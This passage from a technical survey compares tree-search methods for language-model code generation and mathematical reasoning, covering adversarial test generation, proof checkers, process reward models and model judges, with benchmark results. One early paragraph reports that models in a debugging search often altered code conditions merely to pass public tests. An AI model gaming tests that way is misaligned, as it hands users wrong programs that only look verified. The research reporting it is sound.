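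Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many draws are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave each problem a reward of 1 for a correct program, a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and zero if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the experiment, even though the score did not count computation. The first few draws solve the easy problems, and a program that passes on one of the remaining hard problems is probably wrong. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of draws for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

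A tree search can raise the ceiling on accuracy because it can increase p, the share of candidate programs that are correct. If feedback from failed tests raises p from 5% to 20%, and f, the share of incorrect programs that pass the tests, stays at 5%, then 83% of the accepted programs are correct. But f may not stay at 5% when the search favours programs that pass. *RPM-MCTS* (Lin, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested a debugging method that repeatedly shows a model how its program failed. On hard problems, the model often just changed conditions in the code to pass the public tests, without rethinking the logic.

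### Searching for better tests

One reply to Stroebl and colleagues is that a language model can write more tests. They left open whether this would help, but warned that such tests might also reject correct programs, which could make matters worse. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on both points.

Li and colleagues first measured how much the weak tests lowered the score. With the small model Qwen3-4B and at most five public tests per problem, an ordinary MCTS over thoughts solved 43.4% of 300 APPS problems. With all of the hidden tests, the same search solved 55.3%. On TACO, another collection of contest problems, the score rose from 31.0% to 43.7%. They conclude that the original search was already generating correct programs but not identifying them as correct. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but the extra tests also guided the search,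 so the second search may have generated some correct programs that the original never reached.

AdverMCTS tries to close this gap without the hidden tests. It grows two trees, one for solving the problem and one for attacking the solutions. The solver searches over thoughts with PUCT and writes a program for each new thought. If a program passes the public tests and every test that the attacker has found so far, it enters a shared pool. Once the pool holds two programs, the attacker can start:

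1. It selects a promising testing idea and extends it, for example to "try a list with repeated values".
2. The language model reads the programs in the pool and writes several inputs that follow the idea.
3. The system runs the pool on each input and keeps the input that produces the most disagreement. If two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong (assuming that the task has a single right answer).
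4. The language model acts as an arbiter. It reads the problem description and decides which output is correct, or throws the input out as invalid or ambiguous.
5. The new test joins a permanent set. Any program that fails it lowers the value of its node in the solver's tree by 0.1.

At the end, the search picks the program that passes the most public tests and uses the generated tests to break ties. In the example above, programs in the pool would give different outputs for the input [5, 5, 3], and the arbiter would have to account for the word "distinct" in the description. If every program in the pool made the same mistake, however, the attacker would find no disagreement.

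With 16 solver rollouts, AdverMCTS solved 49.7% of the APPS problems, against 43.7% for RethinkMCTS, the next best method. On TACO it solved 38.0%, against 35.0% for PG-TD. These are leads of 18 and 9 problems out of 300. AdverMCTS's gain over the ordinary search over thoughts was about half the gain that using the hidden tests would have given.

The generated tests caught 165 of the 291 wrong programs that had passed the public tests, but they also rejected 16.1% of the correct programs. The reported precision was 79%, meaning that 79% of the rejected programs were wrong. Together, these figures imply that there were about 273 correct programs. The tests therefore raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 48% to about 65%, which is a useful improvement but still leaves about a third of them wrong.

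The method's weak point is determining the correct output for a new test. About 80% of the arbiter's tests were valid when Li and colleagues compared them with reference solutions. When they instead chose the expected output by a vote among the programs in the pool, only 38% were valid, and the APPS score fell to 43.7%, about the same as with no attacker. Giving the attacker a larger budget does not solve this. Going from one rollout per round to two raised the score on competition problems from 31% to 36%, but larger budgets helped little and sometimes hurt. Li and colleagues attribute this to longer searches finding inputs that make the programs disagree for bad reasons, such as the input being barely valid. The attacker has the same problem as the solver because it, too, is optimizing an imperfect score.

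The attacker's tree seems useful. Drawing test ideas independently gave 45.7% on APPS, and choosing branches of the tree at random gave 43.7%.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker has an f of zero, because if it accepts a proof that a program meets its specification, the program does meet it. The limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe therefore does not apply. But somebody has to write a formal specification, and the model has to write a proof as well as a program.

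*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree search around two languages with such checkers, Dafny and Coq. Dafny finds many of the proofs automatically, while the user must supply more of the steps in Coq. One task is to define arithmetic expressions, write an optimizer that removes every addition of zero, and prove that the optimizer never changes an expression's value.

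The checker can also score unfinished programs, which tests rarely can. The model adds a line of Dafny or a Coq command, and the checker returns −1 if there is an error, +1 if everything so far is valid, or 0 if the text is still too incomplete to check. After a 0, the model keeps writing. After a −1, the search discards the new text and lowers the value of the node it came from. After a +1, the new text becomes a child node. The search needs no rollouts, which avoids many calls to the language model.

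This score bounds the true value of a partial program from above. Say that a partial program is truly worth +1 if some continuation leads to a complete program that the checker accepts, and −1 if none does. A score of −1 means that the text contains an error that no later text can repair, so the true value is also −1. A score of +1 is the highest possible value, so the true value cannot exceed it. The estimate can therefore be too high but not too low. The search may waste time on a valid opening that leads nowhere, but it should never reject an opening that could have worked. Tests often make the opposite mistake with unfinished programs. (The bound has one exception in practice. If the model reaches a length limit before the checker can decide, the algorithm also returns −1.)

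If a valid but useless opening is scored too high, the search could get stuck on it. To prevent this, each node has an extra child with a starting value of zero and a low prior. When the search selects that child, the model writes another continuation from the same point, so the tree can always grow wider.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested VerMCTS on nine problems in Dafny and six in Coq, using an open-weight coding model from 2023 with 34 billion parameters. With a budget of 5,000 generated tokens, its average success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of repeated sampling. In Dafny this was a fourfold increase, and in Coq repeated sampling never succeeded. An MCTS with ordinary rollouts came second, so checking partial programs contributed a good deal beyond the tree itself. Every method failed on four of the problems. The problem set is small, and the researchers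 tuned the search on one of the problems, but the gap between VerMCTS and repeated sampling is much larger than the differences between most of the test-based searches.

The checker's feedback still has limits. Dafny gives a verdict only after a whole function, so the model may write many lines before Dafny reports a mistake. Coq checks every command, but a long proof needs a plan, and a valid command is little evidence that the plan is good. A checker also guarantees only what the model has proved, which may be less than the task required. Brandfonbrener and colleagues guard against this by adding a second theorem, hidden from the model, that states the required property. Its proof uses the model's theorem, so it fails if the model has proved something else.

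AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used an exact checker on a far larger scale. It searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and learns from the results much as AlphaZero learned from its games. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Gemini, Google's language model, turned about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements for practice. Nobody had to supply solutions, because Lean can check any proof that AlphaProof finds, so the system had a nearly unlimited supply of practice, similar to what AlphaZero got from self-play.

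In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. This was the level of a silver medallist, which no AI system had reached before. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem in the competition.

An exact checker helped a search reach medal level first, but general reasoning models overtook it within a year without one. At the 2025 olympiad, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level with 35 of 42 points and wrote their proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first to earn full marks, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants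 managed this, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026). The same article mentions an investor who informally tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom on the problems and reported 42 points for all four.

### Trained and retrieved scores for single steps

Most software has no formal specification, and a search over written plans has to judge ideas as well as finished programs. In mathematics, researchers often do this with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. This is harder for code because a step in a mathematical solution often contains a result that can be checked, whereas a step like "use a hash table" could lead to either a correct program or a wrong one. DeepSeek also had trouble training value models for tree search.

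*CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as *RethinkMCTS*, introduces a model of the same name that scores a thought by the programs that follow from it. To make the training data, the researchers ran a tree search on 600 APPS problems and labelled each thought with the average share of hidden tests that the programs beneath it passed. If three such programs passed 100%, 80% and 30% of the tests, the label would be 0.7. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to predict this label. Its input includes the problem, the thoughts, a program written from those thoughts, and the results of running that program on the public tests.

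When a program fails a public test during the search, CodePRM scores each thought that led to the program, and the main language model rewrites the thoughts that score below a threshold such as 0.5. Raising the threshold makes the model rewrite more thoughts, but this did not reliably help, perhaps because the model then replaces good thoughts with bad ones.

CodePRM can also pick the best of several independent attempts. The table shows how many of 100 APPS problems at each level GPT-4o-mini solved with at most 16 rollouts or attempts. Skywork-PRM-7B is a process reward model for both mathematics and code.

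| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with CodePRM | 62 | 57 | 29 |
| *RethinkMCTS* | 59 | 49 | 28 |
| Best of 16, chosen by CodePRM | 54 | 52 | 23 |
| Best of 16, chosen by Skywork-PRM-7B | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| One direct answer | 35 | 29 | 16 |

On interview problems, sampling with CodePRM did better than *RethinkMCTS*, a tree search without a trained scorer. The comparison with Skywork is less fair, because CodePRM takes the test results as input and Skywork doesn't. In the *RethinkMCTS* experiments, sixteen plain samples from GPT-4o-mini beat Skywork's scores, so CodePRM's advantage over ordinary sampling is probably much smaller than its advantage over Skywork.

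The test results were essential. When the researchers trained a process reward model in the usual way, without the programs and their test results, it chose among attempts no better than random scores did. CodePRM therefore adds to the information from the tests but can't replace it.

RPM-MCTS avoids training a scorer by looking up steps that are known to work. Lin and colleagues took correct solutions to 11,038 contest problems and had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, break them down into 82,923 algorithmic steps. They stored each step with its problem and the steps before it as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. When the search proposes a new step, the system turns the problem and the plan so far into a vector too, and finds the closest match in the collection. The selection rule then becomes

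Q + β·√(ln N / (1 + n)) + α·K

where K is the similarity to that match, from 0 to 1, and α and β are both 0.5. The other symbols have the same meanings as in UCT. K is available before the model has written any program, so it can guide the search to a promising step that has not been tried. Q comes from running a complete program on the public tests, combined with a language model's evaluation.

With at most five rollouts, RPM-MCTS raised average scores on six sets of problems by 7.7 to 11.9 points over a single direct answer, depending on the model. Very little of this gain came from the stored steps. With Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, removing them lowered the average by about 1 point. The loss was 4.7 points on the two hardest sets, but on APPS interview problems the search scored 72.0% without them and 67.3% with them. Similarity is a poor guide to correctness when similarly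 worded problems need different algorithms. Removing the test results from the score lowered performance more than removing any other part of the method.

Lin and colleagues also trained Doubao-1.5-pro, a ByteDance model, on 2,400 of the solutions the search found, along with 170,000 other examples. Its score rose from 46.2% to 50.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 37.6% to 38.5% on SWE-bench, though the other examples may account for some of the gain.

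### A language model as the judge

The easiest score to set up is the language model's own rating. It needs no tests, specification or training data, and it can be applied to any step. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate such ratings have to be for tree search to be useful. CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote database queries from English questions in the Spider and Bird datasets, and short Python programs for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

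The first experiment compared tree search with two simpler methods, using simulated judges of different quality. Each judge's score was computed from the correct answer and then inverted with a set probability, so a judge with 80% accuracy gave the wrong verdict about one time in five. Re-ranking draws five programs and keeps the one the judge scores highest, and iterative correction revises a complete program over several rounds. When the judge's accuracy was 80% or lower, tree search did worse than both. Its performance rose sharply at 90%, where it began to overtake them.

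Next, they measured real judges by giving them pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong. These are the percentages of pairs in which the correct program got the higher score:

| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5 with execution results | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

On the database tasks, no judge came near 90% accuracy without running the programs. Showing GPT-3.5 each program's output raised its accuracy to about 90%, but tree search with this judge still performed about the same as re-ranking. It answered 66.0% of the Spider questions correctly, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking, and 22.7% of the Bird questions, compared with 22.3%. It also took 263 seconds per Bird question, while re-ranking took 18. With a perfect judge, tree search scored 76.2% on Spider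 and re-ranking scored 71.0%, so tree search did benefit from a more accurate judge.

The 90% figure does not necessarily apply to every tree search. Chen and colleagues used a search that always extends the highest-scoring partial program and stops when a complete program has the highest score. It gives no bonus to rarely visited branches, so one undeserved high score can commit it permanently to the wrong branch. UCT would eventually try other branches. However, the simulated errors were random, while a real judge tends to misjudge the same program in the same way each time, and repeated visits do not correct that.

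The judges in the table are also old, and current models are much better at finding errors in code, but a more capable judge can still be overconfident. *RPM-MCTS* compares its method with SRA-MCTS, a tree search in which the model scores its own steps. With Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, SRA-MCTS averaged 61.7%, compared with 64.6% when the same model answered directly. Lin and colleagues found that on simple problems the model gave its own steps perfect or nearly perfect scores, which ended the search before the plan was complete.

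## Tree search against repeated sampling at equal cost

A tree search generates many programs, so it should beat a single answer from the same model even if the tree contributes nothing. To measure what the tree adds, researchers have to compare it with repeated sampling that uses the same amount of computation. In theory, the tree can save almost all of the work or almost none, depending on how much information the search can get about a program before the program is complete.

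### What early feedback is worth

Suppose a program requires 20 choices and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. A whole program is then correct with probability (1/2)^20, so repeated sampling needs 2^20 (about 1.05 million) programs on average, or about 21 million choices in total.

Now suppose that a check after every choice shows whether it was right. The model retries each choice until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average, so the whole program takes about 40 attempts. The compute needed grows exponentially with the number of choices under repeated sampling, but only linearly under search.

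As in the earlier calculation of step sizes, this advantage disappears if the only check is a pass or fail on the complete program. Search can then only avoid writing the same program twice. If every choice has two equally likely options, searching without repeats takes about 524,000 attempts on average, which is only a twofold saving over sampling.

Between these extremes, a check might come after every few choices. The model then has to get a whole block of choices right before it learns anything:

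| A check after every | Average attempts at a block | Choices in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 choice | 40 | 40 |
| 5 choices | 128 | 640 |
| 10 choices | 2,048 | 20,480 |
| 20 choices | 1,048,576 | about 21 million |

A check after every choice can also be unreliable. Suppose it accepts every right choice and 10% of the wrong ones, and the search restarts whenever the finished program is wrong. About 15% of the finished programs are then correct, and the search makes about 245 choices in total. If the check accepts half of the wrong choices, the total is about 89,000. Even a poor check can save a lot of work, provided its mistakes are independent of each other.

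Real code falls somewhere between a check after every choice and a single check at the end. A proof checker that examines every command, as in VerMCTS, comes closest to the first. Ordinary tests can be run only after a rollout has completed the program, and one wrong choice can make the program fail all of them. Sometimes the tests distinguish the choices quite well, for example if one test uses an empty list and another uses repeated values. An error message that includes a line number gives even more precise feedback.

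Models rarely have to choose between two equally likely tokens 20 times in a row, because they give one token nearly all the probability at most steps. If a problem has only three such choices, sampling needs eight programs on average, and a search with perfect feedback needs six rollouts. Tree search should therefore help most on hard problems with informative tests. PG-TD's results against sampling fit this pattern.

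### How far repeated sampling goes

Repeated sampling is a strong competitor to tree search. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to make up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite. Coverage, the share of issues that at least one attempt solved, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

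Brown and colleagues found that coverage often grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. They model it with an exponentiated power law, which one can write as

coverage = exp(−a·k^(−b))

where k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench figures has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It passes through 32% at 10 samples and 50% at 100, so each tenfold increase adds 16 or 17 percentage points.

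The chance of success on any single problem levels off quickly, but this growth stays steady because problems differ widely in difficulty, and each increase in the budget solves some harder ones. Twenty draws solve most of the problems on which one draw in ten succeeds, and 200 draws solve most of those on which one in a hundred does.

A tree search that makes 250 attempts at each issue therefore has to beat the 56% coverage of repeated sampling. Beating the 15.9% from a single attempt would not show that the tree helps. Coverage assumes a perfect judge of which attempts are correct, but imperfect tests affect both methods, since a tree search usually relies on the same tests to choose its final program.

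Researchers have defined "equal cost" as equal numbers of programs, model calls, tokens or arithmetic operations, or as equal running time, and the choice can change the result. Independent samples all use the same short prompt and can run at the same time, whereas tree search has to wait for earlier results and often adds old programs and error messages to later prompts. Counting only calls or programs ignores this extra time and text, so it tends to favour tree search.

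### Equal computation in mathematics

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, made one of the more careful comparisons, although they used mathematics problems instead of code. They measured compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations the model performs. Their main models were the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics, and a separate reward model scored the solutions. They chose the final answer by either best-of-N or weighted voting, which picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total score.

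On 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, MCTS did worse than sampling at every budget. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rollouts, which use much of MCTS's computation to estimate how good its nodes are. Many of those paths never become finished solutions, whereas sampling finishes every solution it starts and so has more votes to count.

However, voting also has a limit. Wu and colleagues proved that its accuracy converges, as samples are added, to a value that depends only on the model's probabilities and, for weighted voting, the reward model's scores. For example, if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a simple vote among five samples might be right by luck, but a vote among a thousand almost certainly won't be. To go beyond this limit, a method has to change which solutions the model produces.

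Their own tree search, REBASE, does this without rollouts. It writes several versions of the first step, has the reward model score them, and divides the next round of sampling among them. A step with score R gets a share of the budget B equal to

B × exp(R/T) / Σ exp(R/T)

rounded to a whole number, where the sum runs over all the steps at that depth and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. With B = 16, T = 0.3 and scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the three steps get 11, 4 and 1 continuations. The search then repeats this at the next depth until all the solutions are complete.

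REBASE beat independent sampling with less computation. With Llemma-7B, 32 solutions from REBASE reached 46.8% accuracy, while 256 independent samples reached 45.5% and used almost seven times as many FLOPs. With Llemma-34B, 32 solutions from REBASE reached 49.2%, while 64 samples reached 46.7% and used 1.7 times as many FLOPs. The two methods did about equally well on easy problems. REBASE's advantage came from the harder ones, as the coin-flip model would predict.

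The FLOP figures for sampling rise almost exactly in proportion to the size of the model that writes the solutions, so they apparently leave out the 34-billion-parameter reward model. Both methods need its scores, so including it probably would not change which one performs better. For code, such a reward model is harder to get, and voting is less natural because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

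### A search that got worse with a larger budget

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that more search can make the answer worse. They tested an AlphaZero-style search, with PUCT and a trained value network, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each step in the search was a line of text. The model was Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, with extra training on each task.

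They compared this search with their own version, ReSCALE, at similar numbers of tokens. These are the average accuracies on GSM8K:

| Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

Best-of-32 scored 53.4% with about 3,500 tokens, and the largest AlphaZero-style search scored practically the same with about five times as many. On Game24, the AlphaZero-style search fell from 84.3% at the medium budget to 82.9% at the large one, while ReSCALE rose from 83.4% to 85.3%. Best-of-32 scored 54.1% on Game24, far below both.

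Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in failed searches, PUCT had spent most of its visits on a few options. A larger budget made this imbalance worse. The search then tended to continue from the most visited step, even when a rarely visited one was better. An early error in the value network could therefore attract more and more visits and determine the answer.

ReSCALE changes how the search divides its visits at the root:

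1. The model proposes a set of possible next steps. The search gives each one the score g + log p, where p is the step's prior and g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution.
2. It keeps the M steps with the highest scores. Adding Gumbel noise to log p and taking the top M is equivalent to drawing M different steps at random according to their priors, so a less likely step has a fair chance of getting in.
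3. It gives all M steps the same number of simulations, then adds a term to each score that grows with the step's estimated value.
4. It drops the lower half and divides the next round of simulations equally among the rest. This is called sequential halving, and it continues until one step remains.

With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, the search runs three rounds of eight simulations. Each step gets one simulation in the first round, the four survivors get two each in the second, and the last two get four each in the third. A step with a lucky early score therefore can't use up all the simulations before the others have been properly tested. Below the root, ReSCALE uses a different rule that combines the priors with the value estimates and corrects for how often the search has already visited each step.

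In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Restoring PUCT at the root lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7, so the equal division of simulations matters most.

Ugadiarov and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic tasks, not on code. Program search may be less vulnerable to this failure because it can return the best complete program from anywhere in the tree, so a bad step late in the search doesn't erase an earlier success. It could still waste most of a large budget on one mistaken approach, though sequential halving might help with that.

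### Candidates that are too alike

Sampling and tree search can both fail because the model keeps writing nearly the same program. *SFS* (Light, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Scattered Forest Search, compared several methods that could each write ten programs per problem with GPT-3.5. The model also wrote six tests for each problem, which the methods used to choose the final program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Line search" means revising one program repeatedly.

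| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Leetcode | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 58.5 | 64.9 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 1.8 |
| Line search | 53.0 | 61.2 | 28.9 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| MCTS | 59.8 | 65.4 | 31.7 | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Best of 10 | 65.2 | 64.4 | 33.3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Scattered Forest Search | 67.1 | 65.7 | 36.7 | 20.5 | 4.2 |

Ordinary MCTS scored lower than best-of-10 on three of the five benchmarks. It scored higher on MBPP+ by one point and on CodeContests, apparently by a single problem. On all five benchmarks, line search did worse than keeping the first program. On the original HumanEval, line search found a correct program at some point for 83.1% of the problems, against 75.6% for best-of-10. Faulty tests can make a method submit a wrong program even after it has found a correct one.

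Light and colleagues measured how varied the programs were by converting each one to a vector with CodeBERT, a model trained to represent code, and comparing the vectors. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.9998 for MCTS, 0.9983 for best-of-10 and 0.9945 for Scattered Forest Search. The MCTS candidates were the most alike, presumably because children of the same node start from the same program and feedback.

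Scattered Forest Search aims to make the candidate programs more varied. It starts from several programs, each written under a different instruction, such as to prioritise speed or readability. Before revising a program, the model lists several ways to improve it, and each child program follows one of them. The search also passes information between branches about which changes have helped. Removing the varied instructions and directions for improvement cut the HumanEval score from 82.5% to 75.6%, a much larger drop than from removing either the multiple starting programs or the sharing between branches.

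But varied prompts don't require a tree. In another experiment, Light and colleagues gave repeated sampling a different prompt for each of its ten programs:

- With the same prompt each time, it solved 72.5% of HumanEval.
- With lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", it solved 74.4%.
- With instructions about coding style, it solved 79.4%.
- With roles such as "You are a perfectionist", it solved 81.9%.

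The last figure is about one problem short of the full tree search, so nearly all of the gain over plain sampling on this benchmark seems to come from variety. HumanEval is easy, and the tree may contribute more on harder problems, but a fair comparison would have to give the sampling baseline varied prompts too. Ten programs is also a small sample, and the count leaves out the calls in which the model proposes directions and writes notes.

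### Going wider or deeper

Standard MCTS is also at a disadvantage to repeated sampling because it usually gives each node a fixed number of children. If the limit is five and none of the first five programs is any good, the search has to keep revising them, while repeated sampling can write a sixth. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki et al., 2025) introduces adaptive-branching MCTS (AB-MCTS), which removes this limit. At every node, the search can either go wider by writing a new child or go deeper by moving to an existing child and improving on it.

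UCT can't make this choice because an unwritten program has no average score. AB-MCTS instead estimates a probability distribution for the score that each option would produce. In one version, AB-MCTS-M, the score r of a new program in the branch under child j is

r = α_j + noise

where α_j is the general quality of that branch. The model also treats the qualities of all the branches as draws from one shared normal distribution. An unwritten branch is simply another draw from it. The search then uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing one random score from each option's distribution and following the option with the highest draw.

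Suppose one branch has scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and another has scored 0.2 and 0.3. The search will usually go deeper into the first. But the two branches differ a lot, which suggests that a new branch could also turn out much better or much worse. The estimate for a new branch is therefore wide and sometimes yields the highest draw. As results accumulate, the estimates narrow, and the search less often starts a new branch because of uncertainty alone.

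Inoue and colleagues allowed every method 128 model calls per problem. Standard MCTS added five children at a time. They used public tests during the search and hidden tests to score the final program. ARC-AGI, the third benchmark in the table, consists of visual puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples and write it as a Python program. Scoring allows two final answers per puzzle. All figures are percentages.

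| Benchmark and model | Sampling | Standard MCTS | AB-MCTS-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8 | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o | 37.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | 15.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 16.0 |

AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling on the programming contests by 1.1 to 2.7 points, a consistent but small gain. With GPT-4o, standard MCTS fell slightly behind sampling on both contest benchmarks. Even with the same number of calls, tree search can use more tokens, because revising a program requires a longer prompt.

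On ARC-AGI, repeated sampling did better than tree search with both models. A program built on the wrong rule may be hard to repair, so a fresh guess can be more useful than a revision. But when Inoue and colleagues extended the budget to 512 calls with DeepSeek-V3, sampling began to level off and AB-MCTS overtook it, so the better method can depend on the budget. The opposite happened on PG-TD's interview problems, where sampling overtook tree search as the number of programs grew.

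The largest gain came from machine learning tasks, where the score improves gradually and a good program is worth refining. Inoue and colleagues used three competitions from MLE-Bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions. In a task to identify who wrote horror stories, AB-MCTS reached an error of 0.38, against 0.47 for sampling and 0.45 for standard MCTS. In predicting the properties of transparent conductors, its error was 0.060, against 0.065 for sampling, but repeatedly refining one program did marginally better, at 0.059. In the third competition, predicting whether requests for free pizza would succeed, AB-MCTS and sampling tied at 0.72 (higher is better). Each result comes from a single run, since testing one candidate could take an hour on an expensive graphics processor. Model calls cost much less than testing in such tasks, so counting candidates is a reasonable measure of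 cost.

AB-MCTS can also use several language models at once. It keeps a separate estimate of how well each model does on the current problem and uses Thompson sampling to choose which one writes the next program. Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind AB-MCTS, describes a test of this in *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*. The test used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, with a limit of 250 calls per puzzle. With OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini alone, repeated sampling found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles and AB-MCTS for 27.5%, a lead of about five puzzles. Adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 raised AB-MCTS's share to just over 30%. In one case, the other two models used a wrong program from o4-mini as the starting point for a correct one.

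Part of that last gain may come from using three models rather than from the tree search. The 23% for sampling comes from o4-mini alone, so a closer comparison would divide 250 independent samples among all three models. A puzzle also counts as solved in these figures if any generated program is correct. When Sakana AI used a simple rule to pick two final answers from the three-model search, the score dropped to 19.2%.

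### Tree search against repair

*ReMCTS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a tree of whole programs with a memory of past mistakes. After a failed attempt, the model writes down the type of error, its cause and a possible repair. Later prompts include recent notes from the same branch and the two most relevant notes from anywhere in the tree. The selection rule also uses the notes, adding a bonus to branches with promising repairs and a penalty to those that resemble serious past failures.

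With some of the tests visible, ReMCTS did better than direct generation in 8 of 10 combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and did slightly worse in the other. Over all 2,955 attempts at a problem, the success rate rose from 69.4% to 77.6%. But direct generation produced a single program without using tests, while ReMCTS could use the visible tests and write up to 40 programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the search.

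In closer comparisons on MBPP with no visible tests, all using Qwen3-8B, ReMCTS solved 66.7% of the problems, best-of-32 solved 60.0%, and 16 rounds of repair on a single program solved 62.3%. The methods rank differently by tokens than by running time. Repair used the most tokens, about 15,800 per problem compared with 10,300 for ReMCTS, but took less than half as long as ReMCTS. Best-of-32 used the fewest tokens, about 8,300.

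The sampling baseline in these tests looks too weak, however. One direct answer from Qwen3-8B solved 64.2% of the problems, more than best-of-32 did. The model chose among its 32 programs using tests it had written itself, but poor choices cannot fully explain the gap. In a smaller run with eight samples, at least one program was correct for only 61.8% of the problems, so even perfect choices would have solved fewer than the single answer. More samples from the same distribution should not lower coverage, so the baseline must have drawn worse programs, perhaps partly because it used a higher temperature, which makes the output more random. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the single answer solved 71.9% and also beat ReMCTS, which solved 70.5%.

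The experiments with visible tests give a better idea of what the tree contributes. This table shows the percentage of problems solved. "Tree only" is a similar search without the memory and some of the other additions. "Repair" revises one program for up to eight rounds.

| Model and benchmark | Tree only | Repair | ReMCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HumanEval | 86.6 | 86.6 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HumanEval | 93.9 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
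| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HumanEval | 96.3 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 66.7 | 82.0 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, MBPP | 71.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MBPP | 75.9 | 94.2 | 81.0 |

ReMCTS beat the simpler tree search in every row, by about five points on average, and used only 4% more tokens overall in these settings. The shared notes explain some of this gain, since removing them lowered the score by about one point on average across settings with and without tests, with the largest losses on MBPP. Removing the notes from the same branch had no consistent effect. The trees were very shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.2 to 1.6, so much of the search consisted of writing several first attempts and revising some of them once.

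On HumanEval, repair without a tree did about as well as the simpler tree search. On MBPP, it beat full ReMCTS by 8 to 13 points with all three models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the short tasks, where a single visible test can give the model most of the information it needs. Repair needed an average of only 1.4 to 2.6 rounds per problem.

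## Reasoning models that search within their own chain of thought

In some of the ReMCTS experiments, repairing a single program worked better than searching a tree of programs. Reasoning models take this idea further. They are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. There, a model can try an approach, check it, find an error and go back. This is still search, but without a stored tree, a selection rule or a separate value estimate.

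Suppose the task is again to return the second-largest distinct value in a list. The model might first plan to sort the list and take the second item from the end. It then tests the plan on [5, 5, 3], gets 5 instead of 3, and revises the plan to remove duplicates first. The failed attempt stays in the context while the model writes the new plan. In a tree search, the new plan could be a separate branch, and its prompt would include the earlier failure only if the scaffold added it. The disadvantage of a chain of thought is that the model has to write everything in sequence, and nothing pushes it towards neglected approaches the way the exploration bonus in UCT does.

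### How a model learns to backtrack

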